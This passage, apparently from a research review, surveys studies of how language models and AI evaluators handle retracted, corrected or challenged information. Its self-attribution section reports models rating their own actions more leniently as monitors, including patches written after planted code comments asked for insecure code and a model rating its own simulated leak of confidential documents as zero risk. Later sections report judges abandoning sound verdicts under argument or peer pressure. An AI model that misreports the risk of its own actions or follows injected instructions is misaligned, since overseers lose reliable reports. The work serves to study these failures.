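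A retraction adds tokens with their own keys and values, but it leaves the earlier ones in place and unchanged, because each token draws only on the tokens before it. To ignore a withdrawn passage, the model must therefore have learned to give it almost no weight once a retraction has appeared, or to cancel its effect in a later layer. By the formula in *DropKV*, removing a token with weight p and value v changes a head's output a by p(a − v)/(1 − p), so a token whose value is far from a can have a noticeable effect even at a low weight.

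The passage can also act indirectly, through the text that follows it. Suppose a judge reads a false score of 1, then the student's answer, then a retraction. The model processed the answer with the score already in its context, so the keys and values it stored for the answer may reflect the score. *KVEraser* (2026) describes everything stored after a deleted passage as "contaminated" by it, and notes that exact removal requires processing the later text again. Blocking the model's attention to the withdrawn evidence, as Park and colleagues do, leaves in place any influence the evidence had on the keys and values stored for later text.

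A person's memory of a retracted claim may fade, or may come to mind without the correction. In a transformer, the stored words stay the same, and only the weight that later tokens give them changes. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) still borrow psychology's distinction between information that memory holds and information that a person can reach when needed, but they use it as an analogy and do not claim that the mechanism is the same.

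### Old values and current ones

Guo and colleagues built a benchmark, Controlled In-Context Memory, to test whether models use the latest version of a fact when earlier versions remain in the context. In a preliminary test, lines of text repeatedly assigned new values to the same variable. Qwen2.5-7B made almost no mistakes when the variable had only one value. In 20-line lists, its accuracy was 91% with two old values and 51% with eight. Of 333 wrong answers across the test, 331 were old values of the right variable.

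The main part of the benchmark has 1,200 dialogues in which a user changes preferences about food, music or ways of learning. In half of them, the user mentions an old preference again shortly before the question. The researchers then changed the wording of that last mention. The table shows how often each model answered with an old preference in these 600 dialogues.

| Last mention before the question | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4o |
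|---|---|---|
| The user is "still thinking about" the old preference | 84.8% | 19.0% |
| The old preference "is no longer current" | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Neutral text with no preference in it | 17.0% | 2.8% |

The top row overstates the problem, because a user who is still thinking about an option may have gone back to it. The other two rows are better evidence. Qwen2.5-7B gave an old preference more often after a sentence declaring it obsolete than after neutral text. In a separate test, moving such a sentence from at least 20 messages before the question to within eight raised the rate of old answers from 14.8% to 36.7%. Only the position changed, so it caused the difference. GPT-4o never returned an old value in that test. A retraction that repeats a false score just before the verdict might affect a weak judge the way the nearby sentence affected Qwen2.5-7B.

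Reasoning models cope well with simple updates. When 256 old values came before the current one, GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered all 36 questions correctly, while GPT-4o gave an old value 32 times even when asked to reason briefly. Guo and colleagues also gave four reasoning models booking and scheduling tasks in which later messages changed some requirements and explicitly withdrew others. These tasks are the part of the benchmark closest to a retraction. Each model chose the best action in 88 to 95 of 96 cases. The other responses were cut off, missing or in an unusable format, and no model clearly chose a worse action.

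Frontier models did much worse on long operational logs, in which 2,048 operations moved items between 16 slots and some operations did not count. GPT-5.6 Sol correctly identified the item in a given slot in 9 of 40 logs. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 18 and ran out of output space on another 9. Both models were right all 40 times when the prompt simply listed the final contents of the slots.

Guo and colleagues treat this as the same failure in a harder setting, but the logs require a long chain of calculations in which one mistake can make the final answer wrong. In one published example, Opus 4.8 traced 210 moves correctly and then followed the wrong slot. All 13 of its wrong answers named an item that had been in the slot earlier. This is weak evidence that old values bias the model's answers, because with 16 items and so many moves, nearly every item will have been in every slot. In another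 set of logs, some operations took effect only if a later line confirmed them. Opus 4.8 answered 12 of 17 correctly, compared with 16 of 17 when each operation took effect where it appeared, but the difference was not statistically significant.

### Information the model has but does not use

A model that answers with an old value might have lost track of the current one. To check, Guo and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that uses the model's internal activity as it answers to predict which of 21 possible values is current. When the models wrongly gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current value an average probability of 84.8% for Qwen2.5-7B and 82.2% for Llama-3.1-8B. Probes trained on shuffled labels assigned it 3% to 6%.

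So the current value was still represented inside both models, though slightly less clearly than when they answered correctly. This evidence is correlational, because a probe is a classifier that can extract information even if the model doesn't use it.

The researchers then measured how much attention went to old values. They call a shift towards those values attention drift. In Qwen2.5-7B, old values' share of attention was 19.4 percentage points higher when the model gave an old value than when it answered correctly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was 1.2 points, and its confidence interval included zero. Conflicting updates shifted attention towards old values in five models, but the shift also occurred when the answer was right. These measurements alone cannot show that drift causes the errors.

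For that, the researchers changed the model's computation. They took 120 prompts on which Qwen2.5-7B had failed and renamed the variable in the earlier lines of each to make a matching version that the model answered correctly. They then copied one part of the successful computation into the failed one. The table shows how much of the gap between the two runs this closed, measured by how strongly the model favoured the current value over the old one.

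| Part copied from the successful run | Difference restored |
|---|---|
| Internal states in early and middle layers | −0.5% |
| Internal states in late layers | 78.1% |
| Keys of the old values | 49.2% |
| Keys of the current value | −21.3% |

The keys of the old values are therefore part of the cause. In Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, removing the attention heads that favoured old values corrected 38.4% of the errors, compared with 8.7% for randomly chosen heads.

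Another experiment on Pythia-160M suggests that a correction can work at first and later fail. Replacing the key of the updated value with one from a successful run fixed 93% of failures when the question came immediately, but only 9% when the rest of the conversation, including another mention of the old value, came first.

Directly shifting attention from the old values to the current one raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 41.7% to 88.6%, while a written reminder of the current value raised it to 65.4%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the reminder worked slightly better than the shift, and a simpler form of the shift barely helped Qwen2.5-14B. Because a program had to identify the current value beforehand, the experiment is more useful as evidence that attention controls the answer than as a practical remedy.

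Guo and colleagues also use a simplified one-layer model to explain how several old values can together outweigh the current one, even when the current one has the highest attention score. In this model, the chance of copying a value equals its attention weight. If the current value scores 2 points higher than each old value, it gets e² ≈ 7.4 times the weight of any one of them. Its chance of being copied is then 7.4/8.4, or 88%, when there is one old value, but 7.4/15.4, or 48%, when there are eight. By the same arithmetic, a false score that an evaluator has repeated in several replies could be harder to override than one that appeared once.

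### Being told not to mention something

An instruction to disregard something usually has to name it. Wegner's work on white bears suggests that forbidding a thought makes it more active in people's minds, and two studies have tested whether forbidding a concept does the same inside a language model.

Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, gave nine open models a topic and an instruction not to mention a particular word, followed by up to 1,024 tokens of other text. They measured how probable the forbidden word was as the next word. In most of the models, it was more probable after shorter texts than after the longest ones. They call this effect rebound. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

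The comparison is weak because the prompts with the longest texts also contained the prohibition, just further back. A recent mention of the word could have made it more likely, even without a prohibition. To show that the prohibition itself backfired, the researchers would need to compare it with a prompt that mentioned the word without forbidding it.

Mann and colleagues also disabled attention heads one at a time to test each head's causal contribution. Heads in the early layers tended to make the forbidden word less likely, while some in the middle layers made it more likely. About 15 to 20 heads accounted for at least 80% of the rebound.

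Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, looked at internal activity instead. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to describe a scene, such as an arctic landscape. The prompt either said nothing about a white bear, asked for one, or prohibited mentioning one. Across 17 concepts, probes detected forbidden concepts less clearly overall than requested ones, but far more clearly than unmentioned ones. At the layer where the prohibition had its largest effect, the average probe score was 0.16 for unmentioned concepts, 0.79 for forbidden ones and 0.76 for requested ones.

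The same overall order appeared in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B when the prohibition described the concept without naming it. The prompts were varied deliberately, so the prohibition itself made the concept easier to detect than leaving it out did. The link between that internal activity and what the model writes remains correlational, as Ramnauth and Scassellati acknowledge. Llama's text was slightly closer in meaning to the concept when the prompt prohibited it than when the prompt left it out, but the probes cannot show that the detected activity was the reason.

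The two studies measured different things, though they seem to disagree about whether prohibitions backfire. Mann and colleagues compared a word's probability at different distances from the prohibition. Ramnauth and Scassellati compared forbidden concepts with requested and absent ones. They looked for a stronger effect, in which forbidding a concept activates it more than requesting it does, and did not find it consistently. Both results fit a simpler account, in which naming something activates it and the word "not" only partly undoes this.

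Their results on behaviour are compatible too. In the second study, the forbidden word appeared in none of the outputs when the prompt prohibited it, and in 10% when the prompt did not mention the concept. The zero may be partly an artefact, because the researchers excluded outputs containing forbidden concepts from their analyses of suppression. A word can also become more probable without becoming likely enough for the model to output. Avoiding the word is not enough for an evaluator, which may never mention a withdrawn score and still grade more harshly because of it.

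### Where an anchor acts

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, traced how an irrelevant number changes a model's answer. They put a sentence about a slot machine stopping on some number before each of 100 multiple-choice questions. In the control version, a string of X's replaced the number. They tested Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each in its base version and a version trained to follow instructions.

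They estimated how much each component, and each connection between components, contributed to the anchor's effect. To test these estimates, they ran the control prompt, kept the activity in the highest-ranked parts, and replaced the rest with activity from the anchored run. If the kept parts carry the effect, the model should still give the unanchored answer. On a scale where 1 means full recovery at every circuit size, sets of connections scored 0.92 to 0.97 with the best method, and sets of components scored 0.36 to 0.71. Many connections, rather than a few biased components, therefore seem to carry the anchor's effect.

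The connections that mattered were mostly in the middle and late layers of the Qwen models and in earlier layers of the Llama models. These locations come from the estimates, so they are less direct evidence than the intervention. Within each model, low and high anchors acted through largely the same connections. But when the researchers kept only the top 5% of connections for low anchors, the set found in the instruction-trained Qwen recovered 29% of the effect in the basic one, instead of 92%. A repair aimed at particular connections might therefore stop working after further training.

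An earlier experiment also found the effect in Llama-3.1-8B's early layers. Huang, Bie and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data*, disrupted the model's processing of anchored prompts and restored the activity of one token at one layer at a time. Restoring the anchor's tokens made a difference only before the middle layers. This is causal evidence, but it comes from ten questions. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned the anchor more often in its reasoning on questions where the anchor had swayed it, which is only a correlation.

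Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, removed parts of the prompt in every combination to measure how much the anchor contributed to each possible answer. This method shows which text affects the answer but, as the paper makes clear, not the internal mechanism.

None of these experiments included a retraction. They show how an anchor's effect moves through a model, but not whether a later correction stops that effect or adds an opposing influence further along. An effect in the early layers does not mean that a correction comes too late, because the correction's tokens pass through those layers as well.

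### Same answer, different response to new evidence

A judge that gives the right grade after a correction may still be in a different state than if it had never seen the false score. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) distinguish a belief's content (what it predicts) from its weight (how much new evidence it takes to change it).

Their example is a coin with an unknown chance of landing heads. An ideal observer who begins with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses gives the next toss a (k + 1)/(n + 2) chance of heads. The answer is 50% after either one head in two tosses or twenty in forty, but the observer holds it more firmly after forty. One more head raises the estimate to 60% in the first case and only to about 51% in the second.

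Li and colleagues gave models either a record of 64 coin tosses or a summary with the number of heads and tails. The two forms provide equivalent evidence, so they should have the same weight. The researchers selected cases where both forms led to nearly the same estimate, then added the same 16 new tosses. In four of six models, the estimate moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the record. In Qwen3.8-27B, it moved 2.5 times as far after the record as after the summary. Only in Qwen3-32B did it move equally far after both. Across nine models with up to 397 billion parameters, the 64 tosses had the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when given as a record and 9 to 151 when given as a summary.

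Because the researchers controlled the form of the evidence, these results show that form affects how a model updates. As a tentative explanation, they propose that the models work out the weight of the evidence each time from the text they reread, rather than keeping a running count.

Two interventions support this. In the first, the researchers wrote an estimate directly into a model's internal activity, without any corresponding text. Sixteen new tosses removed at least 88% of the added effect in Llama-3.1-8B and at least 76% in Qwen3-8B, while a neutral passage of the same length left it in place. Qwen3.8-27B, which has a different architecture, kept the estimate about as well as one from a real record. In the second, the researchers blocked later tokens in Llama-3.1-8B from attending to the first 48 of 64 tosses. The record kept 34% of its effect on the estimate and 29% of its weight,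 slightly more than the 25% of tosses still visible. Although the model had processed the visible tosses with the hidden ones in view, most of the influence in this case seems to have come from direct rereading and little from traces in later tokens.

Reasoning in writing made the models weigh the tosses much more accurately. When three of the models wrote out the counts before answering, they gave 64 tosses the weight of 58 to 67, whether they saw the record or a summary. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight close to 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary 55% to 73% of the record's weight.

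Li and colleagues did not withdraw any evidence, so whether a retraction leaves a belief with the wrong weight is still untested. But their results mean that a corrected judge may still be in a different internal state from a clean judge when both give the same verdict. Suppose both judges give an answer 4 out of 5, then both learn that it contains a factual error. If the clean judge lowers its grade to 3 and the corrected judge to 2, the false score may still be affecting the corrected judge. A three-arm test could detect this by adding the same new evidence to every arm after the verdict and comparing how far the grades move.

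## Corrections acknowledged but not carried through

Before a false statement is corrected, an evaluator may already have written a plan, a chain of reasoning or a verdict that depends on it. That text stays in the context, and correcting the original statement does not change it. People have the same difficulty when they work out an explanation and still believe it after learning that the evidence for it was false.

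### A first guess that shapes the answer

*Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, opens with an example in which a user asks an assistant to polish a memo for "tomorrow's review". The assistant assumes the review is a board meeting and makes the memo strategic and upbeat. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a rollout failed. The assistant adds causes and remedies but still plays down the failure. It had guessed the mistaken premise itself and was never told anything false.

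To measure how often this happens, Lin and colleagues built short dialogues in which the first request had several reasonable readings and a later message settled which one the user meant. They used 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, plus 20 handwritten pilot tasks and 30 harder ones. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered them in about 7,160 trials. Gemini 2.5 Pro also graded the replies, including its own, on whether each met the clarified request and how much of the abandoned reading remained in the wording, meaning or structure. The researchers call this leftover "contamination" and report it as an average score, which can exceed 1, rather than as a percentage of replies.

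The same information led to different results depending on its order. The table shows the percentage of successful replies.

| Version of the dialogue | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 54.2 | 62.3 |
| Clarification first | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Ambiguous request first | 42.8 | 45.7 |

Scores were 7 to 10 points lower when the ambiguous request came first than when the clarification did. A simple preference for the latest message is an unlikely explanation, because it should have helped when the clarification came last, but other effects of position are possible. The order of the messages also did not affect contamination the same way in both models, so some of the extra failures may have had nothing to do with the abandoned reading.

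Lin and colleagues then compared how often the models acknowledged the clarification in words with how often they changed the answer to fit it.

| Task | Acknowledged | Revised | Contamination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 84.0% | 94.3% | 0.149 |
| Planning | 96.4% | 93.3% | 0.164 |
| Coding | 93.5% | 86.4% | 0.213 |

In coding, between 7.1% and 13.6% of replies acknowledged the correction without acting on it. The upper bound is the share of replies that did not revise. In writing, the models more often revised without mentioning the correction. Acknowledgement is therefore a poor guide to whether a model has changed its answer, but these figures do not show that models routinely agree with a correction and then ignore it.

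When the ambiguous request came first, 24.4% of coding replies succeeded, compared with 69.3% of writing replies. The researchers think code is the hardest to revise because an early assumption affects the function's inputs, the data format and everything that depends on them, whereas a writer can fix a sentence in place. That is plausible, but a leftover function signature is also easier for a grader to spot than a leftover tone, and the coding tasks may have been harder. The models revised most of their coding answers, so a failure to revise cannot explain most of the failures.

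A written evaluation can have the same kind of structure. A judge given a false bug report might deduct points, call the author careless and assess the error handling more harshly. After a correction, it could restore the points but keep the comment about carelessness and the harsher assessment of the error handling.

### Summaries and instructions to start over

Developers often don't want to keep long conversations in full, so many systems replace the history with a summary. Lin and colleagues found that summarising raised success from 43.2% to 48.7% but also raised contamination from 0.177 to 0.228. They also found that 62.5% of the summaries presented an open question as settled, although only 5% contained the wrong reading. A monitor that summarises its logs could make the same kind of mistake by recording that an agent deleted a backup without noting that the report was unconfirmed.

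More explicit record-keeping did not help. A ledger holding a single current account of the task raised contamination to 0.295. Having the model list several possible readings raised it to 1.029, perhaps because nothing removed the readings the user had ruled out. Step-by-step reasoning left it almost unchanged, at 0.182.

The best results came from a small "rollback" test, in which the prompt told the model after the clarification to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer from the clarified request. The success rate rose from 17.5% to 27.5%, and measured contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages fit 7 and 11 successes out of 40. Even if this test had used all 200 trials set aside for the study's extra tests, the 95% interval for the improvement would run from about −1 to 21 percentage points, treating the two groups as separate samples. The study also didn't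 test the rollback instruction without the misleading context, so the instruction might improve any answer.

Another small test compared policies for handling the ambiguous request. Models that answered directly committed to a wrong reading 40% of the time, with a contamination score of 1.20. Asking a clarifying question first eliminated the wrong commitments but left a score of 0.40. Asking first and then generating the whole answer afresh from the clarified request reduced both to zero. Lin and colleagues present these results as checks on their explanation, not as a general fix. They tested two models from one family, and all the contamination scores depend on a grader from the same family, Gemini 2.5 Pro. A human grader might notice leftovers that it missed, or disagree that some of its examples were leftovers.

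### Errors that a model had the knowledge to catch

Mathematics problems have known answers, so scoring them does not depend on an unreliable grader. In *Unraveling Misinformation Propagation in LLM Reasoning*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 400 problems with plausible but false equations, like those a confused student might include. They counted only the problems that a model had solved without the equations, so it should have been able to recognise the errors. In one condition, they used the system prompt to instruct the model to correct any misinformation and to demonstrate how.

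This is a general warning rather than a retraction because it does not identify the false equation. The table gives each model's accuracy. The clean figures are below 100% because the models' answers vary from run to run.

| Model | Clean | Exposed | Told to correct | Residual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 71.7% | 40.7% | 26.8% | 145% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88.3% | 38.4% | 38.7% | 99% |
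| Llama-3.2-11B | 88.4% | 38.3% | 44.1% | 88% |
| Llama-3.2-90B | 96.4% | 56.7% | 69.1% | 69% |
| Qwen-2-72B | 95.2% | 73.5% | 74.9% | 93% |
| Mixtral 8×7B | 76.9% | 26.4% | 21.4% | 110% |
| Mixtral 8×22B | 88.2% | 55.8% | 55.0% | 103% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.0% | 85.6% | 88.2% | 79% |

The instruction to correct misinformation made three of the models worse. Feng and colleagues classified the models' reasoning steps to find out why. Without the instruction, models tried to correct the false equations in 14.5% of cases and followed them in 41.75%. With it, they made a factually sound correction in 48.25% of cases, an unsound one in 34.75% and none in 17%. They still followed the misinformation in 31%. In the smallest Llama model, the instruction raised attempted corrections from 2.25% to 51.5%, but almost all of the additional ones introduced or left an error.

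GPT-4o-mini comes closest to acknowledging an error without carrying the correction through. The instruction raised its rate of attempted corrections from 9.25% to 94.25%, but its accuracy rose by less than three points. Part of the remaining gap came from the instruction itself, which lowered accuracy on problems with no false equations from 98.0% to 96.1%. The share of the accuracy loss that remained is 79% when measured against the 98.0% baseline and 64% when measured against the 96.1% baseline.

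These models date from 2024, and today's best models would probably catch many more of the errors. The experiment is still useful because it distinguishes trying to make a correction from succeeding, and an evaluator's operator may see only the attempt.

### Corrections that come late in the reasoning

Feng and colleagues also varied the timing of corrections by inserting a true statement of the equation at different points in the reasoning of the three smaller Llama models. Corrections in the first tenth of the steps worked best, and accuracy declined as they came later. For the smallest model, a correction after the first tenth could leave accuracy lower than no correction at all. By then the model had already calculated with the wrong equation, and the insertion left those calculations unchanged.

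Accuracy did not fully recover even when the first step contained a correct statement. Based on the accuracies Feng and colleagues report, about 81% of the drop persisted in the 1B model, 35% in the 3B and 22% in the 11B. The false equation remained in the prompt, so the models could still use it.

Training worked better than instructions. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 1,054 examples that began with a sound correction. Together with the instruction, this brought its accuracy on the misinformed problems to 95.7%, the same as on problems without errors. Its accuracy on problems without errors had been 98.0% before the fine-tuning, so the model became a little worse at them.

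A different experiment found the same effect of timing in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) altered mathematics and programming problems, let open-weight models start on them, and then interrupted with an update that made each problem equivalent to the original. The original problems could therefore serve as a control. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late.

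A late correction can fail because the model does not accept it, and the work already done was often not the cause. When the interruption came 30% of the way through, about 80% of the errors linked to the update followed what Wu and colleagues call self-doubt, in which a model fails to validate the new information and take it in. Adding a short note that the update was verified removed the loss on the two easier sets of mathematics problems, but only reduced it on competition mathematics and programming. Confirming the source of a late correction may therefore help.

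Models can also recognise that a line of reasoning is unhelpful and continue it anyway. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five versions of DeepSeek's R1-Distill on reasoning that rambled, addressed an unrelated question or solved a slightly altered version of the original. Most of the models correctly classified most of this text as unhelpful when asked directly. But when the researchers placed the same text at the start of a model's own reasoning, accuracy fell, most sharply for complete passages about the wrong question. The larger models were more likely to continue from a short irrelevant opening.

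Adding "But wait, let me think again" produced large gains when the planted reasoning was wrong or solved the altered question in full, and small gains otherwise. The models never regained the accuracy they reached from scratch. Yang and colleagues also found that the models were much worse at recognising a wrong solution than at solving the same problem themselves. A judge that is given flawed reasoning might therefore do better by solving the problem itself than by checking the reasoning for errors.

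### Rating an action as its own

The text left in an evaluator's context is sometimes its own work. A coding agent may write a change and then review it, or a monitor may approve a command and later have to assess the result. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested whether this makes a model more lenient. They had ten models rate actions for correctness or risk from 0 to 10, and presented the same action in different positions:

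- In the baseline, the action appeared in a user's message at the start of a new conversation.
- In the previous-turn format, it appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply.

For fixes to real software faults, the researchers could run the software's tests to see which ones worked. They measured how well the ratings separated working fixes from failed ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failed one. AUROC fell from 0.99 in the baseline to 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format. The models mostly kept their ratings of working fixes and raised those of failed ones, which is the worse direction of error for a monitor.

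Some changes were larger. The researchers planted code comments telling the models to write insecure patches, and kept the cases in which the models complied. In one of these settings, a model reviewing its own patch was five times as likely to approve it. In a simulated office where it could leak confidential documents by email, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 for risk in the baseline and 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

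Khullar and colleagues distinguish stated authorship from implied authorship, where an action's place in the conversation suggests that the model produced it. In the baseline format, the model's average ratings of a patch differed by at most about half a point whether they told it that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. Implied authorship lowered the risk ratings much more, and a larger reasoning budget did not consistently reduce this effect.

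However, the position of the text is not enough by itself to produce the bias. The bias was strongest when the model had generated the action itself, and it often disappeared when researchers substituted another model's work. With patches from another model, AUROC was 0.99 even in formats that implied that the model had written them. When rating essays they had not written, seven of the ten models were harsher if the format implied that the essay was their own. Developers who test a self-reviewing monitor on a fixed set of examples could therefore miss the problem.

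None of these models had received a correction. But when a monitor approves a command because of a false assurance and then learns that the assurance was false, it reviews the command with its own approval in the previous turn. Both the assurance and the approval may influence the new review, and the correction addresses only the assurance. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the action into a new context. Their tests were short, so they do not show how large the bias becomes over a long session.

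### Keeping a first answer

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, measured more directly how much an earlier answer influenced a later one. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city. A second message then gave another model's answer and stated accuracy, and invited Gemma to reconsider. In half the conditions Gemma could see its first answer, and in the others "xx" replaced it. The other model did not exist, so the researchers could make it agree, disagree or give no answer.

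Gemma changed its first answer 13.1% of the time when that answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. When the advice opposed its first answer, the rates were 39.2% and 85.0%. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by about 21 percentage points, although it provided no new evidence. The researchers found the same tendency to keep a visible answer in GPT-4o and o1-preview.

A model that changes its mind less is not necessarily more biased. Kumaran and colleagues calculated how far an ideal reasoner would shift its confidence, given the model's initial confidence and the adviser's accuracy. When Gemma's initial answer was hidden from it, opposing advice shifted its confidence about 2.6 times as far as the ideal, while supporting advice shifted it by almost the right amount. When the answer was visible, Gemma's reluctance to change partly offset this overreaction, and its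 final confidence was closer to the ideal. Removing one of two opposing errors can therefore make the result worse.

When the researchers told Gemma that the visible answer came from a different model, seeing the answer no longer made Gemma less likely to change it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden. Khullar and colleagues found that statements about authorship barely mattered, but the results may differ because their statements accompanied an action in a user's message, where nothing else suggested that the model had produced it. Perhaps a statement can cancel the impression of authorship that a conversation creates, but can't create that impression by itself. Neither study tested both cases.

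### Giving up a verdict under pressure

AI evaluators can also change their verdicts too easily. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini choose the better answer in each of 100 pairs. Later in the same conversation, repeating the question changed 2 of the 200 verdicts, and asking for a neutral reconsideration changed none. Arguing for the other answer changed 49% of verdicts, and 74% when the researchers claimed that experts disagreed.

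Where human preferences were available, 64% of these reversals moved away from them. The judges' new justifications shared, on average, only 23% of their content with the old ones. Dutta and Moharir take this as a sign that the judges were rationalising a change instead of finding an error. This evidence is suggestive, but a judge that had found a real error would also need to write a new justification.

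A second version of the test makes the result harder to interpret. The researchers chose which answer each challenge favoured without regard to the judge's verdict, so about half the challenges supported that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts but did not move towards the favoured answer overall. If neutral reconsideration again changed nothing, these figures imply that the judges abandoned about a fifth of their verdicts even when the challenge supported them. They seem to have reacted more to being challenged than to what the challenge said. A correction that sounds like criticism could therefore change a verdict without making the judge reconsider the evidence.

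Other models' opinions can have a similar effect. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) had four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answer 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then answer again after seeing six simulated peers' answers. In the comparison condition, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers, up 47 points from 15.6% in the comparison condition. When all six gave the right answer, the models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, up 19 points from 32.7%. Qu and colleagues caution that the two figures come from different questions. The models could be corrected only on questions they had got wrong, which were probably harder than the ones they had got right. The peers also gave no reasons, which might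 matter more to a model that could not solve the problem.

The comparison condition exaggerates the difference too. Moving from mixed peers to unanimous correct ones adds three votes for the right answer. Moving to unanimous wrong ones adds five votes for a particular wrong answer and removes all three for the right one. The results also varied between models:

| Model | Rise in harmful changes (points) | Rise in helpful changes (points) |
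|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91.4 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.8 | 15.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 9.6 | 15.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.9 | 1.8 |

Mistral was easier to correct than to mislead. Qwen followed its peers almost every time, whether they corrected or misled it, and its helpful changes rose less mainly because they were already at 55.6% in the comparison condition. The data show an overall asymmetry, but it does not hold for every model, and part of it comes from the study's design.

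Asking the models to reflect on the whole conversation and revise if necessary reduced both harmful and helpful changes, so it did not make them more discerning. Harmful changes under unanimous wrong peers fell from 63.9% to 41.2%, and helpful changes under unanimous correct peers fell from 52.7% to 33.4%. Reflection mostly led models to return to their first answers. That would help an evaluator whose first verdict was sound, but one that had based its first verdict on false information would return to its mistake.

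## Corrections that go too far

An evaluator can also change its judgement too much after a correction. In one study, some people whom a chatbot had misled believed the claim less after the debriefing than they had at the start. In another, jurors who received a package of extra instructions convicted somewhat less often than jurors who had never heard the evidence. Neither study could establish that this was overcorrection. Evaluators can overcorrect too by dropping a conclusion that other evidence still supports, so an evaluator that gives up its verdict whenever it loses a reason will often be wrong.

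### Losing a reason without losing the conclusion

Suppose a man believes the library is closed today because it is a public holiday and because the heating has broken down. Either would be enough to close it. A friend points out that the holiday is next week. The man should stop believing that today is a holiday but still believe that the library is closed.

The man gives up a belief without adopting a new one, which is called contraction. If the friend had said that the library was open, the man would have had to adopt that belief, which is called revision, and find something wrong with both of his reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* sets out the standard account of both operations, AGM theory, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Both follow a principle of minimal change, which *Machine Learning as Iterated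 Belief Change a la Darwiche and Pearl* (2025) describes as altering the existing beliefs as little as possible.

If the heating turns out to be working too, the man has no reason left to think the library is closed. But he has not learned that it is open, so his answer should now be "I don't know".

Programs that reason this way are older than AGM theory. The truth-maintenance system that Jon Doyle described in 1979 stores each conclusion with the reasons for it. When a reason is withdrawn, the program looks for another and drops the conclusion only if it finds none. AGM theory does not record which beliefs depend on which, so minimal change alone would let the man go on believing that the library is closed after losing both reasons. Almeida and Casals (2026) argue in *From Doyle to AGM* that the early programs probably still hold lessons for anyone building a working system.

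### When B loses its priority but has the top score

Park and colleagues tested whether language models can tell when withdrawing a reason for a conclusion also changes the conclusion. In their simplest task, SimplePriority, a model must choose the candidate with priority, or the highest scorer if nobody has priority. In one example, A scores 7, B scores 9 and C scores 5. B has priority, so the model should choose B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. B is still the right choice because it has the top score. In other cases, a different candidate has the top score, so the answer should change.

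The researchers also adapted three existing sets of reasoning problems. In bAbI, the model uses a series of reported movements to work out where a person is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement is true, false or unknown based on a set of premises. The researchers tested ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and kept the whole conversation, including the model's first answer, in the context. The table shows average accuracy when the models answered directly and when they first wrote a brief reason.

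| Task | First answer | Should stay: direct | Should stay: with reason | Should change: direct | Should change: with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplePriority | 100.0% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

On SimplePriority, every model could apply the rule at the start, so the fall from 100% to 46.7% cannot come from a failure to understand the task. That figure is an average, and the models differed widely. Qwen3-32B kept the right candidate 97.8% of the time, while OLMo-3-7B did so 0.2% of the time. When the answer should have changed, OLMo-3-7B was right in 98.9% of cases. It would get almost exactly these scores if it ruled out the candidate that had lost priority and chose the better of the other two.

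Some of the written reasons show this mistake. In one case S scored 837, X scored 774 and U scored 701, and the researchers withdrew S's priority. Gemma-3-27B then wrote that X had "the highest score at 774", excluding S altogether instead of disregarding only its priority. Park and colleagues picked this case because it misled many models, so it doesn't show how common the error is.

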